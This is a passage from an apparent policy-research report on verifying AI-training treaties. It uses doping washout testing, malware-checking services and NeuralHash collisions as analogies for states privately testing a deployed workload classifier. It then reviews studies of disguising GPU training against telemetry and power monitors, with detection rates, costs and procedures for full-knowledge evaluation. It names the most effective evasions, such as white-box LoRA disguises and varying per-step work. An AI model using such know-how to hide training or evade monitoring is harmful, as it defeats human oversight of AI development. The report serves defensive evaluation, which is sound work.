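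The evidence came out only because the state collapsed, by which time departure controls had been running for about twelve years. Officials destroyed or collected many of the documents in 1989 and 1990, but some survived at a military medical academy, where Franke found them while reviewing eastern research institutes (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A senior doctor in the programme sold others to a magazine. The only surviving copy of the 1974 plan was in the secret police's files.

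### Washout testing in Russia

In May 2016, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appointed the law professor Richard McLaren to investigate claims by Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow laboratory. In his first report that July, McLaren (2016) noted that Rodchenkov had run the testing of thousands of Russian and foreign Olympians. His second report, published in December, describes the Russian counterpart of departure control.

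*The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) defines "washout testing" as checking before a competition whether an athlete who has taken drugs will test clean there. The Russian sports ministry used the results to decide who could compete without being caught. Many countries also test their athletes before the Olympics, but a positive result normally leads to punishment.

As head of the accredited laboratory in Moscow, Rodchenkov knew what similar laboratories abroad could detect, particularly the one that would test athletes at the 2012 London Olympics. He used this knowledge to develop a mixture of steroids that would become undetectable sooner. A host state that knew a classifier's threshold could use it in the same way to choose how to disguise a workload.

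In the weeks before the London Games, the Moscow laboratory tested athletes every week in at least two sports, athletics and weightlifting. It recorded the real results on private lists and entered every sample as negative in WADA's database. The lists covered 78 athletes, 38 of whom competed in London. No Russian athlete tested positive during the Games.

The samples stayed in storage, however, and the tests improved. By December 2016, the IOC had retested the London samples of 16 of those 38 athletes, and five were positive for turinabol, the steroid that East Germany had used most. The Moscow lists already included turinabol for four of the five, which is good evidence that the lists are genuine. The newer test detected breakdown products that stay in the body for a long time. Rodchenkov had helped develop it and had warned the sports minister that the team would be in trouble if anyone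 retested the samples.

The retests show the limits of private testing. The Moscow laboratory could predict how athletes would do on the tests in use in 2012, but it could not protect them from a better test applied to the same samples four years later. Five out of 16 is not the newer test's detection rate, because some of the other 11 athletes may have been free of drugs by the time they competed, as the ministry intended.

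WADA nearly exposed the scheme much earlier. It had ordered targeted tests in Russia between May and July 2012, and in September it unexpectedly asked the Moscow laboratory to send the 67 samples to Lausanne for retesting. Rodchenkov knew that samples from ten of the athletes contained drugs. Each sample was split between two bottles, an A bottle for the initial test and a sealed B bottle for confirmation. He replaced the urine in eight A bottles, but at the time nobody in Moscow could open a B bottle without destroying its cap.

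The Lausanne laboratory caught one of the remaining two athletes, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova. In December 2012 she wrote to WADA, alleging that someone had swapped the A samples and asking it to test all the B bottles. WADA did not do so, and the laboratory destroyed the samples in March 2013.

Russia fixed both weaknesses. McLaren observed that "every WADA action triggered a Russian cover up reaction". By February 2013, Russia's security service had learned to open and reclose B bottles without obvious damage. The laboratory also stopped using official bottles for washout testing, because they were numbered and WADA could audit or seize them and compare the contents with the false entries in its database. From 2013, athletes supplied their urine in ordinary drink containers, which left no official record.

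As in East Germany, the proof came from people and documents. A German television documentary in December 2014 prompted wider scrutiny, and later that month WADA made an unannounced visit to Moscow and seized more than 3,500 samples. Rodchenkov went public in May 2016. McLaren could not obtain the Moscow laboratory's computer records, but he had Rodchenkov's hard drives and emails. Because much depended on one witness, he also commissioned physical tests. Experts found scratches inside bottle caps from the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and salt levels in some samples that no healthy person could produce.

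### What the laboratories suggest about a treaty

Both governments treated private testing as routine. A treaty could put its members in the same position if it gave each one's national laboratory a copy of the classifier, perhaps so that the member could check that it was fair. An evaluator should then ask who can run the copy and whether the verifier would know. Russia's switch to unofficial containers shows that a register of official samples isn't enough. The device would have to record every run in a log that the host state couldn't erase or bypass.

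The London retests suggest that the verifier should also keep the raw signals somewhere the host state cannot reach. The verifier could then reanalyse them with a better classifier and detect a disguise that passed the first time. This favours designs that send the signal out of the country over those that send only a verdict. The threat of later discovery may deter some states, but it is weaker than in sport. The IOC can take back a medal years later, whereas a state that has trained a prohibited model can copy its weights and keep using them.

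Doping tests are a weaker comparison for a classifier that runs continuously. An athlete can take a drug in spring and pass a test in summer, but such a classifier measures AI training while it happens. The comparison is closer if the classifier measures only at certain times and the host state knows when. Sports authorities had that problem as long as they tested only at competitions. Franke and Berendonk report that women's results in throwing events fell worldwide after some authorities began random tests outside competitions in 1989. The shot-putter who won in 1996 would have come sixth in 1980. The random tests may have caused the fall, but the East German doping programme collapsed at about the same time, and that alone would have lowered the top results.

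### Private services for checking malware

Anyone can obtain antivirus programs, including people who write malicious software (malware). Legitimate scanning services run an uploaded file through many antivirus products and share information about it with the companies that make those products. Malware writers who use these services therefore risk exposing their files to antivirus companies. Scan4You sold the same check without sharing that information.

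According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Scan4you ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. It charged a fee, accepted files anonymously and promised to share nothing with the antivirus industry. *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* (Paganini, 2018) reported that customers could check files against as many as 40 antivirus products. They could therefore query many detectors at once without the detectors' makers watching.

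Prosecutors linked Scan4You to serious crimes. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a US retailer's stores, costing the company about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers. Private testing had become an ordinary step in producing malware, and Citadel's developer built Scan4You into the toolkit so that users could check their files without visiting the website.

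Scan4You lasted for years despite having to advertise to strangers. The antivirus company Trend Micro began studying it in 2012 and was in close contact with the FBI from 2014, according to its *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*. Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after police in Latvia arrested two suspects. A US court convicted its operator, Ruslans Bondars, in 2018, put the losses at $20.5 billion and sentenced him to 14 years.

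Demand for malware-testing services continued after Scan4You ended. On May 27, 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains, including AVCheck.net, which The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* identified from court documents. CyberScoop reported that Dutch authorities considered AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind. The other domains offered "crypting", which alters malware to make it harder to detect. A customer could disguise a file, check it and try again if it was detected. According to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, using the two services together could make malware undetectable.

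These cases show that a detector's verdicts alone are worth paying for, but the size of the benefit is less clear. Neither statement from prosecutors gives the share of files that passed at the first attempt or after repeated changes, and some of the malware might have succeeded without the service. Prosecutors also had reason to choose the most damaging examples. The court's loss figure measures harm but doesn't show how much of it private testing caused.

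Malware authors also have an easier task than a state disguising a training run. They can change a file's appearance with little effort and keep its behavior, whereas a disguised training run must still include the backward pass. But antivirus companies keep updating their products, which forces malware authors to keep testing. A verifier that never refitted its classifier would lose that advantage.

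The host state would be harder to catch than Scan4You because it could test disguises on its own copy of the classifier, without needing customers, advertisements or payments. US investigators working undercover bought services from the AVCheck group, and Trend Micro could study a site that was open to customers.

### NeuralHash and Apple's second check

In 2021, Apple proposed checking photos on iPhones against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. The check used NeuralHash, a program that reduces each image to a 96-bit string called a perceptual hash. Similar images are supposed to get the same or nearly the same hash, so the program can recognise a known image after someone has resized or compressed it. The check was designed to run on users' phones, so Apple had to give users a copy of the program.

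Apple's NeuralHash was on iPhones before Apple expected anyone to study it. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported on August 18 that someone had found the algorithm in iOS 14.3, an existing version of the iPhone's operating system, and worked out how it operated. Researchers could now run it on their own computers as often as they liked. Schneier's post already included the first collision, two different images with the same hash. It also noted that early tests had found simple edits that NeuralHash did not tolerate, so it could miss altered images as well as match the wrong ones.

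One day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) described two more pairs, which a search had found occurring naturally in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. There are 2⁹⁶ possible hashes, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Ten million images form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, so if hashes were spread evenly at random, the chance of even one match would be below one in a trillion. But perceptual hashes are spread unevenly, because similar images are meant to get similar values. An evaluator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on real examples and can't infer it from the number of possible outputs.

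Apple replied that it had designed the system to account for collisions. More than 30 images would have to match before the system raised an alert, and a second perceptual hash on Apple's servers would check them before any reached a human reviewer. Apple did not disclose how the second hash worked, and the blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that the original announcement had not mentioned it. Apple also kept the database of hashes secret, but the blog noted that anyone who had one of the listed images could calculate its hash with the extracted program.

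A test by Roboflow gives some support to Apple's argument. Roboflow ran colliding images through CLIP, a separate image-recognition model made by OpenAI, and CLIP told them apart. Roboflow argued that an image that fooled both NeuralHash and CLIP would be much harder to make. However, whoever made the artificial image was trying to fool only NeuralHash, so the test shows that the two programs make different mistakes but not how well the pair would hold up against someone who had copies of both. Apple's protection depended on keeping its second program on its own servers, and outsiders could not check how good that program was.

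Apple's second check also guarded against false alarms, whereas the error that matters most under a treaty is a missed violation. Apple's critics worried about innocent images that looked prohibited, so it made sense to recheck only the images NeuralHash had flagged. An evader wants prohibited training to look innocent. If the verifier reran only flagged workloads through a hidden classifier, a disguised workload that got past the known classifier would never reach the hidden one. The hidden classifier would have to examine all workloads, or at least a random sample, and its own false alarms would add to the total.

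Keeping the design secret has not been enough to protect image-matching systems from attack. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used black-box methods to produce collisions in both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used perceptual hash (*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*). A verifier that hides a classifier's internals but lets the host state query it freely should expect similar attempts.

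### The cases side by side

| | East Germany | Russia | Scan4You and AVCheck | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the detector | A state laboratory with IOC accreditation | A state laboratory with WADA accreditation | Private services with access to antivirus products | Every iPhone user |
| What they knew | The laboratory's own methods, with espionage on new ones | The laboratory's own methods and the limits of the London laboratory | Each product's verdict | The whole program, but not the second check |
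| What they did | Tested athletes before departure and kept some at home | Tested athletes weekly and recorded false negatives | Let customers test and revise malware | Extracted the program and looked for false matches |
| Known result | Almost no risk, in the German commission's judgement | No positives at the 2012 Games; five in 16 later retests | Use in major crimes; no success rate published | First false match public by August 18, 2021 |
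| How it came to light | The state collapsed and documents survived | The laboratory's former head went public | Antivirus researchers and police investigated | The researchers published their work |
| How long it ran | About 12 years | About 3 years, from 2012 to 2015 | At least 7 years for Scan4You | Not applicable |
| Closest treaty equivalent | A national laboratory with a copy of the classifier | The same, with false reports to the verifier | Unlimited query access without a log | A classifier in the firmware of every chip |

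The dates for the Russian case start with the washout tests in 2012 and end in 2015, the last year in which McLaren found evidence of the wider conspiracy. The two laboratory cases deserve the most weight on motive, because each involved a government under international inspection. NeuralHash is more useful for judging speed, because the people who studied it had no state backing and still needed very little time. None of the cases provides a detection rate that an evaluator could apply to a workload classifier.

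### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Counting these cases can't show how often a party that holds a detector defeats it, because private testing that succeeds rarely becomes public. The people who did it have every reason to keep quiet, and the detector shows nothing unusual. East Germany's programme came to light because the state collapsed, and Russia's because a senior insider left with the files. If neither had happened, both laboratories might still look like examples of honest testing.

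Detectors that nobody defeats are also poorly documented. If a government tries twenty disguises, finds that none works and decides to comply, there is no scandal to investigate. A proper count would have to include every accredited drug-testing laboratory, including those in Cologne, Lausanne and London, and establish what each laboratory's government did with it. The Xbox One's long resistance to attack was unusual because it drew attention, but much of the coverage appeared only after someone had broken the console's security.

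A count of public cases can be the same whether private testing usually succeeded or usually failed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a watched party held the detector in 100 cases and that private testing succeeded in 95 of them. If four successes and one failure became public, an evaluator might infer an 80% success rate. The public record would be identical if testing had succeeded in only 10 of the 100 cases and four successes and one failure had again become public. The evaluator's estimate would be too low in the first scenario and too high in the second, and the evaluator could not tell from the record which error they had made.

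The missing cases probably differ from the known ones as well. Large programmes involve more people who might talk, so they may be more likely to come to light. McLaren linked more than 1,000 Russian athletes to the cover-up, and East Germany's programme involved thousands of athletes, doctors and coaches. Franke and Berendonk were nevertheless struck by how well the secret held. A team that tests disguises for training runs could consist of a few dozen engineers in one building, with no athletes or customers who might talk. A verifier may therefore be less likely to hear about such a team than past exposures suggest.

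The details of each case are more reliable evidence than the number of cases. Two governments that had the equipment and a strong motive used it in private for years. Russia changed its methods within months of WADA's surprise request. An evaluator can reasonably plan for private testing by any state that has a copy of the classifier and has decided to cheat, although these cases can't be used to estimate how often it would work. To estimate that, the evaluator has to give the classifier to testers and record every attempt, including failures.

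## Testing the classifier against an evader who knows it fully

The classifier must stay fixed during a full-knowledge test. If the verifier refits it after the testers have built their disguises, the result applies to a version that nobody has tried to evade. Published tests of workload classifiers differ on whether they allow this refitting, which helps explain how a single study can contain detection rates of both 6% and 100% for the same kind of evader.

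### The procedure

An evaluator can run the test in six steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, including its features, parameters, threshold and any rule for combining windows. Store a copy, so that anyone can later confirm which version the test used.
2. Give all of it to a separate team, along with the fitting data, the same type of sensor and the same type of chip. The team should see the score for each attempt as well as the verdict.
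3. Let the team design, try and revise disguises for an agreed time and with an agreed amount of computing. It logs every attempt, including the failures.
4. Make new recordings of the disguises the team chooses, and score them with the stored copy at the original threshold. A disguise counts only if the model actually learns, so the evaluator also checks that it reaches an agreed level of performance.
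5. Report the detection rate for the worst disguise beside the mean, with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.
6. Report what each disguise cost in lost training speed or extra computing.

The verifier may then use the team's disguises to harden the classifier. This produces a new classifier, so the verifier must freeze it and put it through another round of attack to get a full-knowledge result for it.

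### Where the rules come from

Most of these rules come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err. For years, researchers published defences against them that others soon broke. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) blames much of this on poor testing. It advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to try every attack that might defeat it. An existing attack run with its default settings is a weak test, because its makers tuned it against other defences. Testing the classifier on the same attacks used to train it is also likely to overstate its strength.

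Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker looks for one on purpose.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend finding the strongest attack on each example before averaging across examples. Suppose a team tries two disguises on ten training runs, and one hides runs 1 to 5 while the other hides runs 6 to 10. The classifier detects half the runs under each disguise, so averaging over the disguises and taking the most effective one both give a detection rate of 50%. But a host state can choose the disguise that works for each run and hide all ten, so the recommended method gives a detection rate of zero. An evaluator with enough recordings should report this per-run figure too.

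By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017, but the results were little better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one using well-known techniques. The original researchers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, so a classifier's designers should not be the only people who attack it. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so an evaluator cannot rely on a standard attack program.

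Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in defences for language models. They got past twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. One defence, trained on known attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adapted ones. Four others were separate detectors, the nearest equivalent to a workload classifier. When the attacker could see a detector's score, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

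People also found attacks that automated search missed. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. A test team for a treaty therefore needs experienced engineers as well as an optimisation program.

The percentages from these fields do not apply to workload classifiers, because rewording a text is far easier than disguising a training run. But people testing workload classifiers can make the same mistakes, especially attacking an early version and reporting on a later one. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) avoided this when testing SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents. The researchers had developed the attacks in their main evaluation before the guard was final, so they reran the whole attack process on the finished guard, with the same number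 of samples and refinement rounds. In the category where the guard helped most, attack success fell from 43.3% without the guard to 8.3% with it. An average would have hidden how little the guard helped in the hardest category, where attack success fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

It also helps to write down before the test what each result would mean. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for software that checks an AI agent's actions. For a workload classifier, the evaluator might state the worst-case detection rate below which the verifier would not rely on the classifier alone, since that limit is much harder to set fairly once the score is known.

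### Five rounds against GPU telemetry

The June 2026 paper by Rahman and Tajdari covers more disguises than any other study of a workload classifier. They recorded the nine telemetry signals on nine Nvidia GPU models from four hardware generations, ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

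The disguises belonged to 20 families. Some changed how heavily the GPU worked or how much memory it used, and others imitated different work, mixed training with inference or spread training over several GPUs. Two families came from an evader with white-box access.

Rahman and Tajdari developed the disguises over five rounds. In each round they aimed new disguises at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how well it detected them, and then hardened it. They also ran a held-out strategy test, in which they fitted the classifier on ordinary work and all but one of the disguises, then tested it on the one left out. The table gives the range of detection rates in each round.

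| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detection by the previous round's classifier | Detection after hardening, with the tested disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the GPU works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
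| 4, several GPUs | Spreading training across GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with white-box access | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The hardened classifier caught a disguise 100% of the time in every round when the fitting data included that disguise. It remains unclear how well the classifier detects new disguises.

The paper's three headline averages measure different things. Accuracy was 98.2% across all recordings, in a test that kept each run's windows together but could include other runs of the same workload in the fitting data. In the held-out strategy tests, mean detection was 95.2% over the 18 families designed without white-box access and 92.2% over all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp later quoted 98.2% as the held-out mean, which overstates how well the classifier detected new disguises.

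Even the correct means are a poor guide to what a host state could achieve. They give each family equal weight, so adding easily detected disguises raises them. Without the four multi-GPU families, which the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the time, the mean falls from 95.2% to 93.8%. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. A host state that had tried all 20 would use the one with the lowest rate, 42.6%, which combined white-box access with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

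The multi-GPU result still favours the verifier, because any large training run needs many chips, and the data they exchange gives the classifier more evidence. But all four multi-GPU families date from Round 4, and the white-box round added none. Nobody has yet tested how well a white-box evader could hide training on a whole cluster.

### The order of moves

In Round 5, Rahman and Tajdari let the evader examine the classifier they had hardened in Round 4 and run a copy of it. That classifier then detected the evader's best disguise only 6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari next hardened the classifier on some of these white-box disguises and tested it on the rest. This produced the 43–87% figure in their abstract, but the evader had never studied the newly hardened classifier.

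The three possible scores for the same white-box disguises depend on who moves last:

| Order of moves | Detection rate | Situation it matches |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier fixes the classifier, the evader studies it, and the same classifier judges the disguise | 6–100% | The host state can study the deployed version |
| The evader studies one version, and the verifier then hardens it on other white-box disguises | 43–87% | The old version has leaked, the new one is secret, and the disguise is new to the verifier |
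| The evader studies one version, and the verifier then hardens it on the same disguise | 100% | The old version has leaked, the new one is secret, and the verifier already has recordings of the disguise |

For a host state that holds the deployed classifier, the relevant detection rate is 6%, the low end of the range. The range extends to 100% because some of the white-box disguises failed completely, but a host state can test disguises in private and discard the ones that fail.

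The 43–87% figure would apply if the verifier could refit the classifier after the host state had committed to a disguise. Suppose a prohibited run takes six months and the verifier refits its classifier every month, in offices the host state cannot reach. A disguise designed against January's version would then have to get past five later versions its designers had never seen. If the verifier instead installs each update in a unit on the host state's territory, the host state can study the new version. It can stop training when the update arrives and resume once it has a disguise that works, so the verifier would keep its advantage only briefly.

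Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hardening a classifier on a few white-box disguises makes others much less effective. Their results support this for disguises designed against the earlier version. They did not let the evader try again with access to the hardened classifier, and they say more white-box rounds are needed to learn whether resistance improves generally or an evader with full access can always win.

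The earlier rounds give some reason for caution. The lowest detection rate by the previous round's classifier rose from 6% in Round 1 to 20%, 48% and 71% in the next three rounds, then fell back to 6% in Round 5, when the evader saw the internals. The disguises also changed from round to round, so white-box access may not explain the whole drop. A sixth and seventh round would help show whether hardening has a lasting effect. If the lowest rate rose each time a new evader studied the latest version, hardening would be making the classifier stronger. If it kept returning to about 6%, hardening would protect the verifier only until the host state obtained the next version.

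How the classifier was hardened may also matter. Rahman and Tajdari refitted theirs on recordings of finished disguises. In image recognition, according to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks has failed against adaptive attackers, and only training that generates the strongest attack it can find at each step has produced meaningful robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews a decade of defences, notes that this robustness does not transfer to other kinds of attack. Nobody has reported trying such training on a workload classifier, where generating each attack would mean running and measuring a real training job.

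Round 5 falls short of the full procedure in other ways. The same researchers designed both the classifier and the disguises. They wrote the disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI, and did not try custom programs that control the GPU's individual operations. They used at most eight GPUs at once. A state could assign more people and give them lower-level control of the chips, so 6% may not be the lowest rate an evader could reach.

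### A rule added after the disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a current probe, which takes far more readings, does better against disguises. Their 930 five-second recordings of genuine work cover 17 language models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when it had not seen the model before.

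Gargiulo and Kulp made the 680 disguised recordings by using four strategies on each of the 17 models: splitting up the weight update, slowing the GPU, mixing training with inference, and mixing LoRA with inference. A hardened classifier that had not seen the tested strategy detected training at least 99% of the time for the first three strategies, but 48–88% of the time for mixed LoRA. Detection of mixed LoRA rose to 86–100% when the classifier was fitted on that strategy but not on the tested language model, so an unfamiliar disguise reduced detection more than an unfamiliar model did.

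The range of 48–88% measures something different from Rahman and Tajdari's similar 43–87%, which runs from the mean for one white-box family to the mean for the other. Gargiulo and Kulp's range is a 95% confidence interval for a single strategy, calculated by resampling the 17 models. Their evader also had less information, as they do not describe adjusting any disguise to the fitted classifier. They say the attacks are not meant as a comprehensive evaluation.

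LoRA was hard to detect because the weight update took up only about 1% of the recording, and the classifier's features summarise all five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added what they call a rescue rule, which searches for the update directly. The rule finds the deepest brief dip in current and compares it with the typical level:

depth = 1 − (lowest short-term average ÷ median level)

If the median level is 10 and the lowest short-term average is 4, the depth is 0.6. An idle GPU can also produce a deep dip, so the rule requires most of the signal in the dip to be at low frequencies, as it is during a weight update. When a recording passes both checks, the rule changes the verdict from inference to training. This raised the detection rate for mixed LoRA to 98–100%.

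That result is less independent than it appears, because the researchers had already seen mixed LoRA when they wrote a rule to catch it, even though the hardened classifier was not trained on it. They set the rule's depth threshold so that it would add no false alarms on their genuine recordings. When they set the threshold using only part of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule produced some false alarms.

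No published work seems to have tested the rescue rule against an evader who knows it. Gargiulo and Kulp report no such test. Kimpson mentions the rule's 98% result but did not record any mixed LoRA, and the facility-meter study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham uses a different detector. The figure of at least 98% therefore applies only to a host state that chose its disguise before the rule existed, much as Rahman and Tajdari's 100% applies to a disguise the verifier has already seen.

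The missing test would be fairly easy to run, since the recordings and the rule are public. A team with one instrumented H200 could treat the hardened classifier and the rule as a single frozen system and spend a few weeks trying to evade both. If the team failed, the 98% figure would be much more credible.

### Checking against declared work

Kimpson's November 2026 study used the same type of GPU and probe to test the detector fitted only to declared work. Fitting the detector this way should make evasion harder, because hidden training has to closely resemble the declared work rather than just look unlike training.

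Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and tried five groups of disguises, including alternating training with inference, running both side by side and altering the timing of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with prohibited training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 training episodes that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds of the start. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

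The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during that half-hour of declared inference, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Undeclared non-AI work also set off the monitor almost all the time, so after an alarm inspectors would still have to find out what the chip had been doing.

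Kimpson states that "the evasions did not adapt to the detector". The results suggest that adaptation could matter a great deal. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, and one window of the best-hidden run scored as low as 0.658 even though nobody had tried to lower its score. An evader who fully knows the detector could measure how far each attempt scored above the threshold and work to close the gap. That might be impossible while still training a useful model, but nobody has tried. The check also depends on reference recordings that an operator may be able to corrupt.

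The 99.9% figure therefore comes from a test in which the evader made no use of what it knew. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 6% in a much harder test, so the two figures do not show that checking declared work is more robust than their classifier. Studies that compare ordinary workloads are even further from a full-knowledge test. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, for example, reports that a detector fitted on training runs of one family of language models recognised those of another family and separated them from inference. Such comparisons establish that there is a signal to detect, which evaluators need to know before they test against an evader.

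### Watching a simulated facility for a day

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues gave the evader more knowledge, but they used simulated power data. Their evader, the operator, knows everything about the detector and the meter except the random noise in each reading. It also chooses which jobs run, how to schedule them and what else shares the building.

The detector can follow training's power cycle even if the cycle speeds up or slows down. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out from the rest of its frame. It then finds the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

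score = (total contrast along the path − frequency steps taken) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's power to the frame's median power. A path with an average contrast of 2 and ten steps would score (72 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7, well above the threshold of 0.91. Random fluctuations in inference rarely produce a path that reaches the threshold, because following them takes too many steps.

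Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises at 46 settings. Varying the amount of work in each training step hid 88% of five-minute windows from two simpler detectors, which look for a cycle at a fixed frequency, without slowing the training. The tracking detector detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of the 46 settings. Only an extreme form of the same disguise hid most windows from it (55%), and a variant that they designed later hid 73%.

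These results come closer to a full-knowledge test than Kimpson's do, because the researchers varied the strength of each disguise against a fixed detector and then improved the one that worked. But their search was limited. Inserting idle time hid 24% of windows at one setting, but only 12% at another that slowed training far more. Carlini and colleagues warn testers to look for this pattern. An evader that can tolerate more slowdown can still use the milder setting, so it should never hide fewer windows. If it appears to, the test has probably missed better disguises.

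A training run lasts far longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues also calculated the chance of catching it over a day. They compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. Each window contributes a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p), where p is the share of simulated windows that score at least as high. A score that only 1% of permitted windows reach gives a factor of 5, and one that a quarter of them reach gives a factor of 1. The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row with a factor of 5 would be enough. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, this rule produced three false alarms.

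Against the disguise that hid 55% of windows, this method caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Against the variant that hid 73%, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day.

An evaluator can't turn a window-level detection rate into a daily one by multiplying probabilities, because the windows of one run are not independent. If each of the day's 288 windows had an independent 27% chance of detection, a run would have had practically no chance of surviving the day, but 13% did. Whether the disguise works depends partly on how fast the run cycles, which stayed the same all day. Some runs were easy to catch in almost every window, while others set off the detector hardly more often than permitted work did. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence was not growing on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

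The 87% chance of detection within a day is an average over simulated runs whose speed Kimpson and colleagues drew at random. A host state that knows how the detector works could simulate it in advance and choose conditions in which it performs poorly, so the state's chance of being detected could be far below 87%. The figure applies to an evader that knows which disguise to use but does not plan the rest of its run around the detector.

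A better calculation from the same data would help the verifier only a little. Kimpson and colleagues replaced the single best path with a sum over all possible paths, which is the best method under their model of a wandering cycle. Detection in five-minute windows rose from 45% to 61% for one form of the disguise and from 28% to 36% for the other. Detection with real meters could be better or worse than any of these figures, because the researchers designed the inference part of the simulation themselves and had no measurements from a large facility to check it against.

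### What a disguise costs

A disguise that works may still be too slow or too expensive for a state to use. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the loss of training speed on four language models and found that it ranged from 28.1% to 69.3%, compared with ordinary training of all the model's weights. Kimpson and colleagues instead measured the extra time needed for the same amount of training. To compare the two, an evaluator can use

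extra time = 1 ÷ (1 − lost speed) − 1

With the same number of chips, a 28.1% loss of speed would lengthen a 100-day run to 139 days, and a 69.3% loss would lengthen it to 326 days.

Varying the work in each step did not slow the simulated operator's training, but it made the model learn less from the same data. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small language model with 30 million parameters. To reach the same result as ordinary training, the form that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more computing, while the form that hid only 55% needed 267% more. LoRA limits learning in a different way, by restricting which parameters the training can change, and the speed figures do not include this effect.

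The table sets each cost beside the detection rate for the same disguise.

| Study and disguise | Extra time or computing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, splitting up the weight update | 39–126% more time | 100% of recordings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, mixing LoRA with inference | 51–226% more time | 48–88% of recordings, or 98–100% with the added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues, inserting idle time | 159% more time | 76% of windows |
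| Kimpson and colleagues, varying the work in each step | 267% more computing | 45% of windows, and every run within six hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues, the later variant | 93% more computing | 27% of windows, and 87% of runs within a day |

Splitting up the weight update was a bad choice for the evader because it added overhead and never disguised the workload. The later variant is the most worrying. A state with twice as many chips as it needed could absorb a 93% increase without finishing much later.

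These overheads were measured on researchers' own disguises, and a more skilful evader might need less extra computing. When Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for ordinary and disguised training, the extra computing for the later variant fell from 93% to 81%. They do not know whether the overhead would be similar for a large model. An evaluator should therefore present a measured overhead as an upper limit on what that disguise requires. The energy of the backward pass is different, because an evader can't avoid it however well it knows the classifier.

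A disguise can leave traces that the sensor under test does not measure. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. The difference was 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts for several disguises that kept the main processor busy. A second meter would have exposed those disguises. But the evaders were trying to fool only the GPU's counters, so the result does not show whether the meter would catch evaders who knew about it. If a verifier plans to use both sensors, the test team needs to know about both from the start.

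## Testing against private queries and home-made copies

If a sealed unit keeps its classifier's parameters secret but shows the host state a verdict on each workload, an evader still has query access. If the unit hides its verdicts too, the evader can build a substitute classifier and practise on that. Evaluators need to know how much weaker an evader is in each case than one with white-box access.

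### Finding a cheap way past a linear classifier

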